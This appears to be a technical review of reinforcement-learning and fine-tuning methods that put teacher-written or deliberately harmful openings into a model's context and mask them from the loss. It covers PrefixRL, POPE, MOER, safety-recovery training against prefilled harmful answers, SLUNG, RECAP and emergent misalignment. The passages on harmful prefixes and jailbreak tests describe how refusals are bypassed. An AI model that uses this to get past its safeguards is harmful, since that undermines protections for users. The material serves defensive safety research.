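Tasks that a policy fails on every attempt are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a 4B Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and it solved fewer than half of them in 32 attempts each. They first tried remedies that need no outside text. An entropy bonus and a looser upper clipping limit each made the output increasingly random without solving more problems. Rewarding a group of attempts for containing at least one success does not help when they all fail. When easier problems were mixed in, the policy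 kept improving where it already earned rewards but made less progress on the hard problems. They attribute this to ray interference, a known tendency of reinforcement learning on several tasks at once.

Giving the model the first few steps of a known solution can restore the training signal. Setlur and colleagues gave a model prefixes of different lengths from correct solutions to five problems. Its accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix contained a key idea, such as the right theorem to use, and then jumped. Researchers disagree about whether the loss should cover the prefix.

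### PrefixRL keeps the opening as masked context

The main policy in PrefixRL was an 8B Llama 3.1 model that Setlur and colleagues had fine-tuned on long worked solutions from a public dataset. They chose 1,000 competition problems that this model failed to solve in 512 attempts, then kept sampling until it produced one correct solution to each. The "teacher" in this experiment is therefore the policy itself before reinforcement learning.

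Each solution was cut at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and each opening was appended to a separate copy of the problem. The training set contained 3,000 problems with an opening and the 1,000 originals, and the policy made eight attempts at each problem in a batch. The loss covered only the text the policy wrote. Attempts that shared an opening formed their own group, so the baseline was the policy's success rate when continuing from that opening.

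All methods had the same compute budget, which for PrefixRL included the search for correct solutions. The strongest alternative was SFT on the stored solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. On the original problems, without a prefix, PrefixRL's final training accuracy was over three times the alternative's, a lead of more than 45 percentage points. With a 4B Qwen3 policy, the lead was 30 points. PrefixRL was also about twice as compute-efficient. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, the Llama policy's pass@1 was 12 points higher with PrefixRL than with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

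The SFT baseline was at a disadvantage because 1,000 solutions are few enough to memorise. After SFT, the policy's entropy fell as low as 0.01 during reinforcement learning, and its pass@64 began to drop after about 100 updates. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger set of solutions would ease these problems but require more resources up front.

### What the PrefixRL theorems assume

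Training on altered problems could in principle produce a policy that is good only at the altered problems. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for their mixture is also a best policy for the original problems. PrefixRL maximises

$$\underbrace{\sum_{(x,h)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,z_{\le h})}[r]}_{M\ \text{problems with an opening}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r]}_{J(\pi),\ \text{the original problems}}$$

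where $z_{\le h}$ is the first $h$ tokens of the stored solution to problem $x$, and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proof makes two assumptions: every stored solution is correct, and some policy that the model can represent reproduces all of them with certainty.

The left-hand sum is at most $M$, so the total is at most $M + J(\pi)$. The policy that reproduces every stored solution maximizes both sums, so any other policy with the same total also maximizes $J(\pi)$.

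This argument holds only if the mixture includes the original problems. Without them, a policy that completes every opening perfectly but could never write one would also be optimal. A model too small to solve everything may also have to lower one sum to raise the other.

Another theorem limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The shortfall in reward is at most a constant multiple of

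$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(TF/\delta)}{N}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the policy that reproduces the stored solutions and the starting policy, $T$ is the number of updates, and $N$ is the number of continuations sampled per update. $F$ is the number of candidate critics, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails.

The algorithm in this proof differs from the one in the experiments because it trains a critic and, half of the time, adds the stored solution's next token to the opening before the policy continues. The critic can thus learn that the teacher's token leads to success, and the update then makes that token more likely. In the experiments, the policy learns about the teacher's next token only if it samples that token itself. The bound therefore applies to a method that evaluates teacher tokens by their results instead of only masking them.

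To show how large the benefit can be, Setlur and colleagues construct a task in which the policy must output a secret string of bits and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With 40 bits, a random guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Given the first 39 bits, it succeeds half the time, so the policy can learn the last bit and then work backwards to the first. This requires openings of every length. If the shortest opening covered 40% of the string, as in the experiments, the policy would still have to guess the first 16 bits, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. PrefixRL's success on the original mathematics problems therefore depends on something the proofs leave out.

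### Transfer to problems without an opening

Setlur and colleagues found that training only on problems with an opening improves performance on the same problems without one, an effect they call back-generalisation. They measured it by restricting training to openings in a limited range of lengths and testing the policy at all lengths, including zero. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then for shorter openings, and eventually with no opening. When they trained only on very long openings, the improvement took much longer to reach problems without an opening, but was measurable after 800 updates.

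One explanation is stitching, in which the policy learns to finish from a good intermediate point and later benefits whenever it reaches that point unaided. This could happen even if the policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible text. Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching isn't the full explanation, because the policy also changes how it begins a solution, even though it never practised beginnings.

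Part of the evidence comes from tracking keywords in solutions to two hard problems. For one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the policy initially used it in about 90% of its continuations. Training reduced the policy's use of this theorem and increased its use of another, which had initially appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same shifts appeared when the policy attempted the problem without an opening. It was therefore not just copying the masked text, although two problems are a small sample.

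Another test trained the policy on one problem with a different, already solved problem in its context. When the two problems called for similar ideas, the policy reached 63% pass@4 on the problem it was trained on and 60% on the solved one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the first problem alone reached only 18%, with little transfer to the other. The policy learned to solve the problem in its context, but the mask kept it from memorising the solution text, and the probability it gave to that text barely rose.

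Qu and colleagues give more weight to stitching. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a policy that starts from a teacher's opening may restate or recheck parts of it and so visit points that it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the policy to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the opening. With this instruction, the policy did better on problems with an opening but worse on the original problems without one.

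This result also shows a limit of the mask. When the policy restates the teacher's idea in its own words, those words have a mask of 1 because the policy sampled them, and a successful run reinforces them. Some of the teacher's content may therefore enter the loss through the policy's paraphrase. The two explanations are compatible, and Setlur is a lead author of both papers.

*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support on much easier problems. A small Gemma model wrote the openings for a 7B-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. Reinforcement learning trained the policy only on its own continuations. All scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with no opening provided at test time.

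| Training of the 7B policy | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| GRPO without openings | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| GRPO, openings on 20% of prompts | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| GRPO, openings on 50% of prompts | 39.2 | 67.9 |
| GRPO, openings on all prompts | 38.6 | 68.5 |

The policy in the last row never practised a problem from the start, yet, as back-generalisation predicts, it gained as much in pass@1 as the policy that always did.

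Another language model judged that most of the openings were unhelpful or misleading. Shen, Zhang and colleagues think that unfamiliar openings help by making the policy less certain and so more likely to explore. Openings from other Qwen models were more often correct but raised pass@128 little or not at all. The gain from 20% to 50% is uneven enough to suggest that chance played a large part, so the three-point improvement in pass@128 needs to be replicated. Still, wrong openings did no visible harm in any version, which would be surprising if the policy had been learning to write them.

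### Gradient noise from old solutions as targets

Setlur and colleagues also tried training on the stored solutions with importance weights. Whenever all attempts at a problem failed, they added its stored solution to the batch and gave each token the weight

$$w_t = \frac{1}{R(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $R(x)$ is the number of attempts the starting model $\pi_0$ had needed to solve the problem. The factor $1/R(x)$ corrects for keeping only the successful attempt.

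To measure noise, they kept running averages of each update's gradient $g_t$ and of its square, separately for each parameter $i$:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t^2$$

$$\text{signal} = \|m_t\|_2, \qquad \text{noise} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \big(v_{t,i} - m_{t,i}^2\big)}$$

The importance-weighted run had noisier gradients than ordinary reinforcement learning and a spike in gradient size. PrefixRL had a stronger signal and less noise than either.

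Some of PrefixRL's advantage comes from sampling fewer tokens, which reduces noise. Because the prefix supplies the opening, the policy wrote less than half as many tokens per batch as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The importance-weighted baseline was also unusually weak. The starting model had failed each problem 512 times, so $R(x)$ was typically in the hundreds or thousands, and a stored solution's tokens began with a weight of around 0.002 or less. Setlur and colleagues attribute such tiny weights to the solutions being unlikely under the policy, but at the start of training the ratio is exactly 1, so the reduction comes entirely from the factor $1/R(x)$. They also describe a cap of 0.01 on the weights, but the printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would make 0.01 a minimum. The experiment is good evidence against this correction, but weaker evidence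 about losses such as LUFFY's, which don't use it.

PrefixRL beat LUFFY, a separate baseline, by more than 10 points in pass@k on three competition benchmarks. In that test, LUFFY learned from the policy's own old solutions, although it was designed for solutions by a much stronger model.

### Human solutions as guidance or as targets

POPE uses openings from solutions written by people. Qu and colleagues selected problems that their 4B Qwen3 model failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human solution that let the model succeed at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They told the policy to study the partial solution and complete it. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without an opening, and excluded the human text from the loss.

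They compared this with SFT on the same human solutions and with SFT on the human opening followed by a successful continuation by the model. The table gives percentages for problems without an opening.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
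| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on human opening and model continuation | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

POPE's clearest gain over reinforcement learning is in pass@16, a difference of about 25 problems out of 256. The benchmark gains are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.5 points is about one problem.

Training on the human solutions lowered the AIME score well below the untrained model's. People usually publish short, polished solutions, while this model had learned to reason at length, try ideas and check them. SFT on 256 short solutions probably taught it to stop doing so. The drop was smaller when the model had written the second half of the target.

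The comparison changes both the mask and the training method, since POPE learns from rewards and SFT does not. Qu and colleagues say in one passage that the SFT rows include later reinforcement learning and in another that they are SFT alone. In a separate experiment, they ran reinforcement learning starting from an SFT model. Entropy collapsed, and the policy solved fewer hard problems than with POPE. They left out LUFFY because they couldn't get it to train stably on the human solutions.

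Teacher-written prefixes helped most when the training set mixed hard problems with a larger number of easy ones, as most practical training sets do. With 256 hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a pass@1 of 2.2% on the hard problems. Adding the prefixes raised this to 14.0%, almost as high as when the policy trained on hard problems alone.

### Methods that train on the expert's text

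LUFFY trains on complete solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Later methods let the policy write part of the solution and train on the expert's part too.

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, in which the policy continues from an opening of random length taken from an expert demonstration. The loss covers the policy's continuation and the fifth of the expert's tokens at which the policy's entropy is highest. The other expert tokens serve only as context. This selection is meant to train the policy on the expert's choices where the policy is uncertain and skip the words it would have written anyway. According to the paper, the method lets the policy solve problems that reinforcement learning alone can't teach it, with different models and with demonstrations of varying number and quality.

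TRAPO, from *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), gives the policy the start of an expert's solution only when its average reward on a problem is low. It splits the attempts at each problem into small batches and checks the average before each batch. For example, the policy might make its first four attempts unaided. If fewer than half succeed, the next two start from the first fifth of the expert's solution. If the average stays low, the last two start from a longer part of it.

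TRAPO's loss on the expert's tokens, which MOER adopted, also has a different optimum from SFT. Suppose the expert chooses among three next words with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. SFT trains the policy to match those probabilities. With TRAPO's usual threshold of 0.1, the optimum is about 0.63, 0.37 and 0. The policy therefore drops the expert's rare choices, whether they are mistakes or good ideas.

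MOER, by Zhong and colleagues, uses the expert's full reasoning as the prefix for the first 50 updates, then gradually shortens the prefix to a tenth of that reasoning. It trains on the expert's text with a softened loss and replaces each failed continuation with the expert's solution.

Zhong and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same dataset of about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and three tests of general reasoning.

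| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| Prefix-RFT | 44.3 | 55.9 |
| TRAPO | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |

In mathematics, LUFFY and MOER are hardly better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so a model that always solves one more AIME problem it previously never solved raises its average by almost 0.6 points. MOER's 0.9-point lead over the two-stage recipe is therefore small, and each method's score comes from a single training run. The differences in general reasoning are much larger. SFT pulled the model toward mathematics at the expense of other subjects, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse this.

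MOER led LUFFY by 0 to 1.1 points in mathematics on three other models, and by 4.5 points on a coding benchmark. On one of these models, MOER scored 63.8 in general reasoning and LUFFY scored 21.5. But LUFFY's score includes 2.7% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%, so the LUFFY-trained model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected format.

TRAPO scores far below even the untrained model. Its responses kept getting longer early in training until Zhong and colleagues stopped the run. They blame the amount of expert text, which can appear in up to four of the eight attempts in a group. Failed continuations are another likely cause, because they give the expert's tokens a negative advantage. When Zhong and colleagues stopped MOER from replacing failed continuations, it collapsed too, and its best checkpoint scored 46.2 in mathematics. A collapse as complete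 as TRAPO's could also result from a mismatch with the new setup, so it is better evidence that TRAPO is fragile than that it can't work.

If the policy fails after a good teacher-written opening, masking keeps the loss from penalising that opening. The loss still penalises what the policy wrote, and the failure remains useful as a contrast with the successes.

### Is the policy's continuation off-policy?

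Prefix-RFT and TRAPO treat the policy's continuation as ordinary on-policy text and train on it with the usual clipped loss. Zhong and colleagues use MOER's softened loss on the continuation as well, because it starts from an unusual point and failures are discarded.

As evidence, they plot the average probability that the current policy gives to the tokens it is trained on. The average is clearly lower for continuations than for attempts the policy wrote from the start.

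The average also falls when a policy is less certain about what to write next, so a lower average doesn't mean the continuation is off-policy. If a policy chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the word it samples has an average probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.52. In both cases the policy sampled its own words, so the importance ratio starts at 1. Shen, Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of uncertainty and found that their 7B model had much higher entropy in the first steps after another model's opening than after its own, and that the difference then faded.

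A more direct test is to train with each loss. The table shows the relevant versions from MOER's ablation.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full expert solutions, no continuations | 48.6 | 58.3 |
| Continuations with the on-policy loss | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| Continuations with the softened loss (MOER) | 49.1 | 59.0 |

The 0.2-point difference in mathematics is less than half the change that one AIME problem can cause. The softened loss did better on four of the six benchmarks and worse on two, including MATH-500, where it solved five fewer of the 500 problems. These scores do not establish that the choice of loss matters.

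Zhong and colleagues also report that responses became excessively long late in training with the on-policy loss. This is a better reason to prefer the softened loss, but the on-policy version they tested still replaced every failed continuation. The on-policy loss needs those failures because updates from successes and failures that start at the same point cancel out except where the continuations differ, and the policy learns from those differences. Without the failures, every remaining continuation has a positive or zero advantage, so training reinforces all of the continuations' traits, including length. MOER also compares a continuation with attempts that had no opening. If seven unaided attempts fail and one continuation succeeds, the continuation's advantage is 0.875, even if nearly every continuation from that opening would have succeeded.

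PrefixRL avoids both problems because it keeps the failures and compares continuations only with others from the same opening. The continuation is fully on-policy for the goal of solving the problem from that opening, so it needs no correction. The opening still changes which situations the policy practises, and a softer loss on the continuation wouldn't change that. Only the original problems in the mixture, and transfer between them and the problems with openings, address this. In PrefixRL's experiments, training with the ordinary loss on continuations was stable and preserved entropy.

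### Why the results do not yet rank the two approaches

The masked methods and MOER have not met in a common test, and their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | PrefixRL | POPE | MOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the opening | Mostly the policy's starting copy | People | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Training problems | 1,000, all very hard | 256 very hard, sometimes with easy ones | About 46,000 |
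| Policy before training | Already reasons at length | Already reasons at length | Had not learned R1's long style |
| Loss on the opening | None | None | Softened SFT |
| Failed continuations | Kept | Kept | Replaced by the expert's solution |

The policy's earlier training may matter most. SFT on R1's solutions alone raised the score of MOER's starting model from 19.0 to 44.1, so the model could learn a lot by imitating the expert's text. PrefixRL's Llama model had already gone through five passes of SFT on another author's long worked solutions when it achieved good results with a mask. A trainer could reasonably do the same, using a large set of good solutions for SFT first and masked openings later for the problems that remain unsolved.

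The effect of an opening also depends on which model wrote it. Keeping only a model's successful attempts changes its distribution fairly little. If one attempt in 1,000 solves a problem, the KL divergence between the model's successful solutions and all its solutions is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, spread over many thousands of tokens. PrefixRL's openings are therefore mostly in the policy's own style, with a few lucky choices, while R1's text is less likely under the policy throughout. When Setlur and colleagues trained their Llama policy with openings from a Qwen3 model, the results were about as good as with its own openings. However, when most of the openings were long, transfer to the original problems stayed limited even after 800 updates. Llama's openings helped a Qwen3 policy less.

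A masked opening can help only a policy with enough knowledge to continue from it. Qu and colleagues, who favour masking, expect that the model will lack the necessary knowledge for some problems and may then need to be trained on the solution itself.

All of these experiments use single answers to mathematics or coding problems. For an agent, the opening would also contain commands and their results, and the software would have to restore files and processes to their state where the opening ends. The tool output in the opening needs a mask under either approach, so the open question applies only to the teacher's commands and reasoning.

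## Experiments on harmful or flawed text kept as masked context

The opening that a teacher writes is usually text that would be good for the policy to write itself. Some trainers instead insert harmful or flawed text, such as toxic comments or faulty reasoning, because a deployed model will encounter such text and has to respond well to it. They mask the inserted text from the loss so that the policy can read it without learning to write it.

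### Safety-recovery examples

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training chat models to refuse dangerous requests mostly changes the first few tokens of their responses. A model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by giving the answer's first word a probability near zero. Its predictions after that word may stay the same, and training on its own responses rarely corrects them, because a model that always opens with a refusal never writes that word.

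Their remedy was to train on safety-recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$, with the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, h_{\le k})$$

The number of harmful tokens before the refusal, $k$, is 0 in half of the examples and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. These tokens serve only as context for the refusal and are masked from the loss. If SFT computed the loss on them, half of the safety examples would train the model to open with harmful text.

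Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. When a response began with 40 harmful tokens, the share of harmful completions fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Preference training instead puts a loss on the harmful text, lowering its probability relative to a better response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of harmful responses 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

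### Toxic text in SLUNG

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, moved the mask into pretraining. Their method, SLUNG, trains normally on low-risk tokens and applies a different loss at the set $H$ of high-risk positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \notin H} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{i \in H} f(x_i), \qquad f = 0 \ \text{ or } \ f = \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

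Setting $f = 0$ gives an ordinary loss mask. Using the logarithm for $f$ gives an unlikelihood loss, which lowers a token's logit at a rate equal to the token's probability. It therefore barely lowers the logit of a rare slur with probability 0.001, but strongly lowers the logit of a common word with probability 0.9 in the same sentence.

Wang and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model whose earlier data had been filtered for toxicity, on 4 billion tokens. They replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed that filter. A classifier scored each sentence, and the training runs differed in how they used the scores. The last column gives perplexity (lower is better) on new, non-toxic Reddit posts.

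| Model | Non-toxic sentences | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered baseline | Trained | Removed | Removed | 17.19 |
| Masked SLUNG | Trained | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Trained | Trained | Penalised | 17.91 |
| Toxic baseline | Trained | Trained | Trained | 17.41 |

This design separates the effect of having toxic text in context from the effect of training the model to predict it. The filtered baseline and masked SLUNG have the same kinds of targets, so a difference between them comes mainly from having the toxic sentences in context. Masked SLUNG and the toxic baseline have the same kinds of text in context, so a difference between them comes from whether the loss includes the toxic sentences.

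To test understanding, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The filtered baseline did no better than the original OLMo, while both SLUNG models beat even the toxic baseline. To test generation, the researchers scored the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts, and the toxic baseline produced significantly more toxic text than any other model. The SLUNG models still had the best trade-offs between understanding toxic text and avoiding generating it after instruction tuning.

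A classifier on the activations shows that a model represents toxicity, but not that it would handle a toxic user well. Masking also did not fully separate understanding toxic text from generating it. In a smaller experiment with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, adding more of them improved understanding but also made the masked model's own text more toxic, though much less so than the toxic baseline's.

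### How a mask can suppress text without penalising it

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about fictitious authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. The table shows, in percent, how often the models wrote a name and how often they answered correctly.

| Training | Wrote a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
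| Loss on all tokens | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Names penalised | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model almost never did, although no loss term penalized copying. The formula for masked mistakes explains why. An answer can begin with a name or a word like "she", but only words like "she" are ever targets, so training on them lowers the probability of names.

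In the middle of a long toxic passage, every token has a mask of 0, so no training target competes with the toxic continuation. Masking may therefore make the model less likely to start such a passage but teach it little about stopping partway through. Safety-recovery examples teach this by cutting off harmful text at an arbitrary point and training the model on a good continuation.

### RECAP rewards recovery from flawed reasoning

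Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, do something similar with reinforcement learning. Their method, RECAP, trains models that reason in writing before they answer. For a harmful request, the trainer starts the policy's reasoning with the first 500 words of a weaker model's unsafe reasoning. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the inserted reasoning favors refusing. The policy continues from there, and the reward depends only on its final response.

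RECAP uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt does well. It keeps the clipped policy-gradient loss but computes it only on tokens after the inserted prefix, leaving the prefix out of the importance ratios and the token count as well. The prefix tokens remain in the context of every later token, so both probabilities in each ratio depend on them.

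RECAP was not tested with a loss on the prefix, so the experiments don't show what the mask contributes. It probably contributes less than in Qi and colleagues' SFT, because the 16 attempts in a group appear to share one prefix. The gradients on an unmasked prefix would therefore cancel at first, as they do for a shared teacher step.

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the safety-related prompts had a prefix, and none of the mathematics problems did. The table compares RECAP with plain DAPO on the same prompts, using two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

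| Test | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Harmful requests, flawed reasoning inserted | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| MATH500 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

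The tests with inserted reasoning, where the gain was large, closely resemble the training task, though their prefixes came from a different model. The gain on disguised requests is more informative because those tests inserted nothing. It shows that training the policy to continue from inserted openings also changed how it responded when it wrote the whole response itself, as with back-generalisation in PrefixRL. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model questioned its own reasoning in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. Human annotators rated 250 responses from the safety tests and judged 92.8% safe for RECAP, compared with 82.0% for DAPO. The mathematics scores mostly show that RECAP did not harm performance, since the AIME gain is a single problem.

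In one ablation, every harmful request had a flawed prefix, and the policy ended up less safe than when only some did, apparently because it never practised beginning its reasoning safely. In another, the prefixes contained safe reasoning, and the policy ended up less safe than with no prefixes at all. It could earn the reward by going along with the inserted text, and the mask kept it from learning to write that text. DAPO may also have discarded many of these groups because every attempt in them scored well.

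### Loss on flawed text as a cause of bad behaviour

SLUNG's toxic baseline shows that applying the loss to toxic text makes a model write more of it. The harm can also spread to unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, asked which tokens are responsible. Using models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, they measured how much the fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of each token in 6,849 answers. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the same answers, masking the 40% of tokens whose log-probability had risen most. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to eight non-medical questions, each asked 100 times.

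| Loss during fine-tuning | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Loss on particular tokens was enough to cause the wider harm. The bad advice stayed fully readable in all three versions, so its presence in the context was not enough by itself. In the Llama data, high-scoring tokens included many words that gave unwarranted assurance, such as "completely" and "safe", and few medical terms. In the Qwen data, the excess of such words largely disappeared after correcting for each token's predictability.

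The random mask is a weak control, however. The top tenth of tokens accounted for half of the total rise in log-probability, so masking the top 40% removed most of what the model could learn. The resulting Llama model predicted new examples of bad advice much less well than the fully trained one (a perplexity of 12.5 against 6.3) and may have stayed close to its well-behaved starting point. A better control would mask tokens that were equally surprising to the model but had lower scores. Each version also comes from a single training run.

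### What still passes through the context

SLUNG benefits when a model learns from masked text, but the same learning is a problem for a trainer who wants to keep a capability out of the model altogether. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this learning using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, either only masking the loss on medical tokens or also replacing those tokens with a blank placeholder.

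Both methods greatly weakened the models' medical abilities. But when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the model that had read the masked tokens needed only about a quarter as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model as the one that had seen only placeholders. The masked model had evidently learned something useful from the masked tokens, perhaps because understanding medical words helps to predict the ordinary words around them. Replacement also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as often as an unfiltered one, while the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one.

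Masked text can also do harm as context. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) aimed to replace 10% of the words in pretraining text with wrong ones. They trained models with the wrong words only as targets, only as context, or as both. Plausible wrong words, picked by a small language model, hurt prediction of clean text less than random words did when used as targets, but more when used as context.

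Masking the loss on exactly the plausible wrong words undid none of the damage. The masked GPT-2 model was slightly worse than the unmasked one, possibly because the mask also removed about a tenth of the targets. Another version kept the loss on every word and added a learned signal to the input that flagged each wrong word for later predictions. This undid 39% of the damage in one model and 41% in another.

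These errors were isolated wrong words in pretraining, not harmful passages, but they show that a mask that covers exactly those words can miss the main source of damage, because the model is still trained to predict later text from a misleading context.

Other work adds markers to harmful text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a made-up word as the marker and masks the loss on that word alone. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the model was much safer than one that had also been trained to write the marker. The cause is unknown, but a model that can write the marker might switch itself into the marked behaviour. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the loss on hazardous answers when a marker is present and trains the model to refuse when it is absent. The hazardous knowledge therefore stays in the model, and safety depends on users being unable to insert the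 marker.

Flagging text as unreliable suits text that the policy should discount, but it could prevent recovery training from working. Yuan and colleagues mark every word as reliable at test time. If an agent had been trained to recover only from flagged mistakes, its own mistakes would be marked as reliable at test time, so the flawed text in recovery examples has to look like any other text the policy might have written.

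## How training software decides which tokens count

The trainer receives each passage as a run of token ids inside a longer list, regardless of who wrote it. Training software can set the mask from the role label on each message or from a record of which tokens the policy sampled. In the `pytest` run, using role labels gave 50 target tokens, while using the sampling record gave 30.

### Finding the assistant's tokens

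Agent software stores a run as a list of messages, each labelled with its role. A chat template, a small formatting program that comes with the model, joins the messages into one text and adds markers where each begins and ends. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens. The message boundaries are no longer explicit after this step, so the training software has to recover them to build a role mask.

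TRL, a widely used training library, relies on a pair of markers that the template's author places around assistant text. According to Hugging Face's *sft trainer*, TRL's option for training on assistant messages works only with templates that support these markers. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, also gets its assistant mask from the template.

Another method formats the conversation up to each message in turn and assigns the newly added tokens to that message. NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel* describes this as the fallback for templates without markers. The method fails if adding a message changes how the template formats earlier ones. This happens with Qwen3's template, so the fallback works for Qwen3 only on single-turn data.

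Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, replaced the template with a library of Python code for each model family. The library, introduced in *renderers* (2026), labels every token with the message it belongs to.

NVIDIA's training software by default computes the loss on assistant text and tool calls, including any written-out reasoning. These make up 127 of the 502 tokens in its sample conversation. The SFT trainer in prime-rl, Prime Intellect's training software, also computes the loss on all assistant turns, and Prime Intellect added an optional column for excluding individual messages from the loss. In reinforcement learning, prime-rl masks tool output unless the user selects ECHO.

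Manuals like these can show a program's default behavior, but not whether another setting would work better. NVIDIA's guide gives accuracy figures for before and after fine-tuning but labels them as placeholders. The guide's setup masks tool output so that the model never learns to predict the environment, whereas ActObs trains a model to predict it.

### Where role and origin disagree

| Text | Role mask | Origin mask |
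|---|---|---|
| Command the policy sampled | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant header or empty reasoning block supplied by the template | Sometimes 1 | 0 |
| End-of-turn marker the policy sampled | Usually 1 | 1 |
| End-of-turn marker that software added to a cut-off turn | Usually 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's step stored as an assistant message | 1 | 0 |
| Policy's own summary, stored as a user message | 0 | 1 where the policy wrote it, 0 afterwards |

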